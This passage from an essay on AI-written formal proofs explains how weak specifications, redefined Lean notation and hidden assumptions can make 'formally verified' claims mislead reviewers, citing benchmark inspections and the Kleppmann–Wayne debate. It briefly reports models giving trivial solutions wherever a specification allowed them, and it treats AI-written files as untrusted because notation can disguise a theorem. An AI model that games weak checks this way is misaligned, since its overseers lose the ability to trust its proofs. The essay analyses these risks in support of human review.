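It looks complete. The number that `add` returns must equal the sum of the two numbers it received. But everything depends on `str2int`, which turns a list of bits into a number. Slightly simplified, its definition is:

```
str2int []        = 0
str2int (x :: xs) = x + 2 * str2int xs
```

Here `x` is the first bit and `xs` is the rest of the list. For `[1, 1, 0]` the definition gives 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 × 0) = 3. Most people would read 110 in binary as 6, because they put the largest place first, whereas this definition puts the smallest first. Many programs store large numbers that way, so the definition may be right. A reader who sees only the theorem can't tell whether it is. Nor can they tell that the specification is weak, because `[0, 1]` and `[0, 1, 0]` both stand for 2, so `add` can attach any number of extra zeros and still meet it.

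In a real project, a definition can depend on a chain of others, some of them from imported libraries. An imported definition may be low-risk if it is widely used. For example, thousands of people have used Lean's definition of the natural numbers and proved familiar facts about it, so an error would probably have surfaced. Definitions that an AI wrote for one project and nobody has used for anything else are more of a concern. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to review partly because its statement needs no such definitions.

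Assumptions can be just as hard to find. In Lean, `axiom` introduces a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, but a person still has to judge whether they are true. SP1 produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. The Ethereum Foundation compared the announcement of a formal verification of SP1 with the Lean code behind it. Some of the assumptions it found in the announcement are common to most such projects, such as that Lean's core is correct and that the developers translated the official description of RISC-V accurately. Others are specific to SP1: that the mechanism connecting its separately verified parts works, that memory behaves consistently, and that certain lookup tables are right.

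These details matter because a theorem about each part doesn't establish much about the whole system if the connections between the parts are assumed. SP1's developers disclosed them in the last section of their announcement, but someone who read only "formally verified" would not know about them. Keles complains that people mean many different things by that phrase, and no longer feels much more confident in a system described that way.

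Lean files can define their own notation, so a familiar symbol may not have its usual meaning. Honest authors use this to make mathematics easier to read, but when an untrusted AI wrote the file, a reviewer can't rely on the text of the theorem alone. As a precaution, a person can write the final statement in a separate file. Lean's developers now offer a checker that compares the theorem the AI proved with this trusted statement.

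### How much reviewers catch

Bursuc and colleagues inspected some of the specifications in their benchmark by hand. For each combination of language and source, they picked five tasks at random from those a language model had solved. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. Most of these problems were in Verus, where specifications translated from Dafny had lost part of their meaning. The Dafny sample had no comparable problems, though models gave trivial solutions there when a specification allowed it.

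A language model had already compared the translated specifications with their sources, so the inspection found faults that an automatic check had missed. The percentages are rough because, with 25 combinations, the sample can't have been larger than 125 tasks, and it gave a source with 60 tasks the same weight as one with thousands. The sample also included only solved tasks. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they were probably more common in the sample than in the whole benchmark.

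The inspection can't measure how much people missed. That requires establishing the right answers another way, as Silva and colleagues did when they rechecked the human labels in Dafny-Synthesis. By their recheck, the annotators had missed 37% of the weak specifications, even though the Dafny methods were small and the annotators' only task was to judge the specifications. The annotators may have used "strong" more loosely than DafnyCert does, so some of these misses may be harmless.

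Even careful reviewers miss a lot. CLEVER's human-written specifications contained errors even though the functions were only a few lines long, so one reader may have missed faults in Philipp's 5,084 lines.

Reassuring names make the reader's job harder. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, Wayne examines an AI-written specification in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. The project exchanges security data between computers, and one of its properties has the name `UnsignedImportMustBeDenied`. Simplified, the specification contains a definition and a property to check:

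```
canImport  =  unsignedAllowed or signed

check:  if not unsignedAllowed and not signed,
        then not canImport
```

The property follows from the definition by logic alone, since an "or" is false when neither half is true. Its name describes a sensible security rule and its formula seems to express that rule, but the check would pass whatever the real software did with unsigned data, because the real software doesn't appear in it. At most, the check confirms that the author typed the definition correctly. Wayne also noticed that the specification doesn't compile, so its owner can't have run it.

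A reviewer who checks only whether a property is true can approve one that rejects no faulty program. It is more useful to ask which faulty program the property would reject. A reviewer who asks this about the sorting specification that allows an empty list will quickly find the gap. Philipp's reviewing agents worked in much the same way when they looked for counterexamples. Back-translation can help people who don't read formal languages, and Sion and April's Verification Contract lets them approve guarantees in ordinary English, but in both cases somebody still has to think of the program that shouldn't pass.

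### Is the specification the easy part?

Kleppmann and Wayne agree that proofs are becoming easier to produce and that much now depends on the specification. They disagree about how much of the problem remains. Kleppmann considers writing a specification vastly easier than writing a proof by hand, and expects AI to help by translating between formal and ordinary language. Kleppmann acknowledges that the translation could lose details, but considers that risk manageable.

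Wayne replies that making specifications easy to write doesn't help if they don't verify anything. By March 2026, 4% of the specifications on GitHub in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time, contained the word "Claude". Wayne takes this as a sign that many people had wanted to use formal methods but lacked the skills. In Wayne's experience, AI-written properties are mostly obvious ones that fail only if someone forgot a condition or didn't update a variable. The valuable properties concern errors that appear only after several steps or an unlucky order of events.

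Wayne gives one counterexample. Cheng Huang, an engineer, used AI to write a specification of a storage system with the property that every read of a piece of data must return a version at least as new as every version saved before the read. This property is subtle in Wayne's sense because a violation could depend on how many reads and writes overlap. But Huang was already an expert, and the system had an earlier specification in another language. Wayne can usually get better properties from a model than clients can, which suggests that the user's knowledge still matters a great deal. Even so, Wayne and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good *liveness* property, which requires that something eventually happens, such as the arbiter granting every request.

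Wayne thinks AI makes formal methods accessible to ordinary programmers if it cuts the practice they need from 80 hours to 20, but not if it only cuts it to 75, and doesn't know which is closer. Wayne also says the post might be out of date by June. Models have improved since the post was written, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did well on CLEVER's small functions. But on SWE-Proof's real bug reports, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still often left out required behaviour.

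Verification has spread, as Kleppmann forecast. Keles (November 2026) thinks it is hard to deny that AI has made formal verification mainstream. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a typical success. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the code of a related product in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, welcome this as a way to find bugs but don't think it shows whether the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved to the specification, the model of the system and the choice of assumptions.

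Errors in the specification matter much less when it is used to find bugs than when a proof replaces testing. If a property is too weak, the search misses some bugs, but the ones it finds are still real, and a developer can confirm each by running the code. If someone stops testing because the proof succeeded, bugs that the weak property allows can go unnoticed. Kleppmann looks forward to programmers relying on proofs and no longer looking at AI-generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

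The comparison with compilers is helpful up to a point. Programmers can ignore machine code because the same compiler translates millions of programs, which exposes its errors, and because they can still read and test the program they wrote. Some specifications have similar advantages. Anyone who checks certificates for logical formulas can use Philipp's 26-line specification, and Anthropic's model of RISC-V and Linux is used in 239 proofs. Many people have a reason to examine such specifications, and each use is another chance to find a mistake.

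Most software isn't like that. A company's rules for refunds or access to documents apply to one system, and perhaps only one person will read the formal version. Kleppmann's comparison between the work of specifying and proving also matters less for such software, because once AI writes the proof with almost no human effort, the alternative to reading the specification is reading or testing the program. For `Max`, the exact postcondition is shorter than the code and easier to judge. For the Django form with its invalid dates, a complete specification has to define what happens for every kind of bad input, and a few readable tests may be a better use of the reviewer's time.
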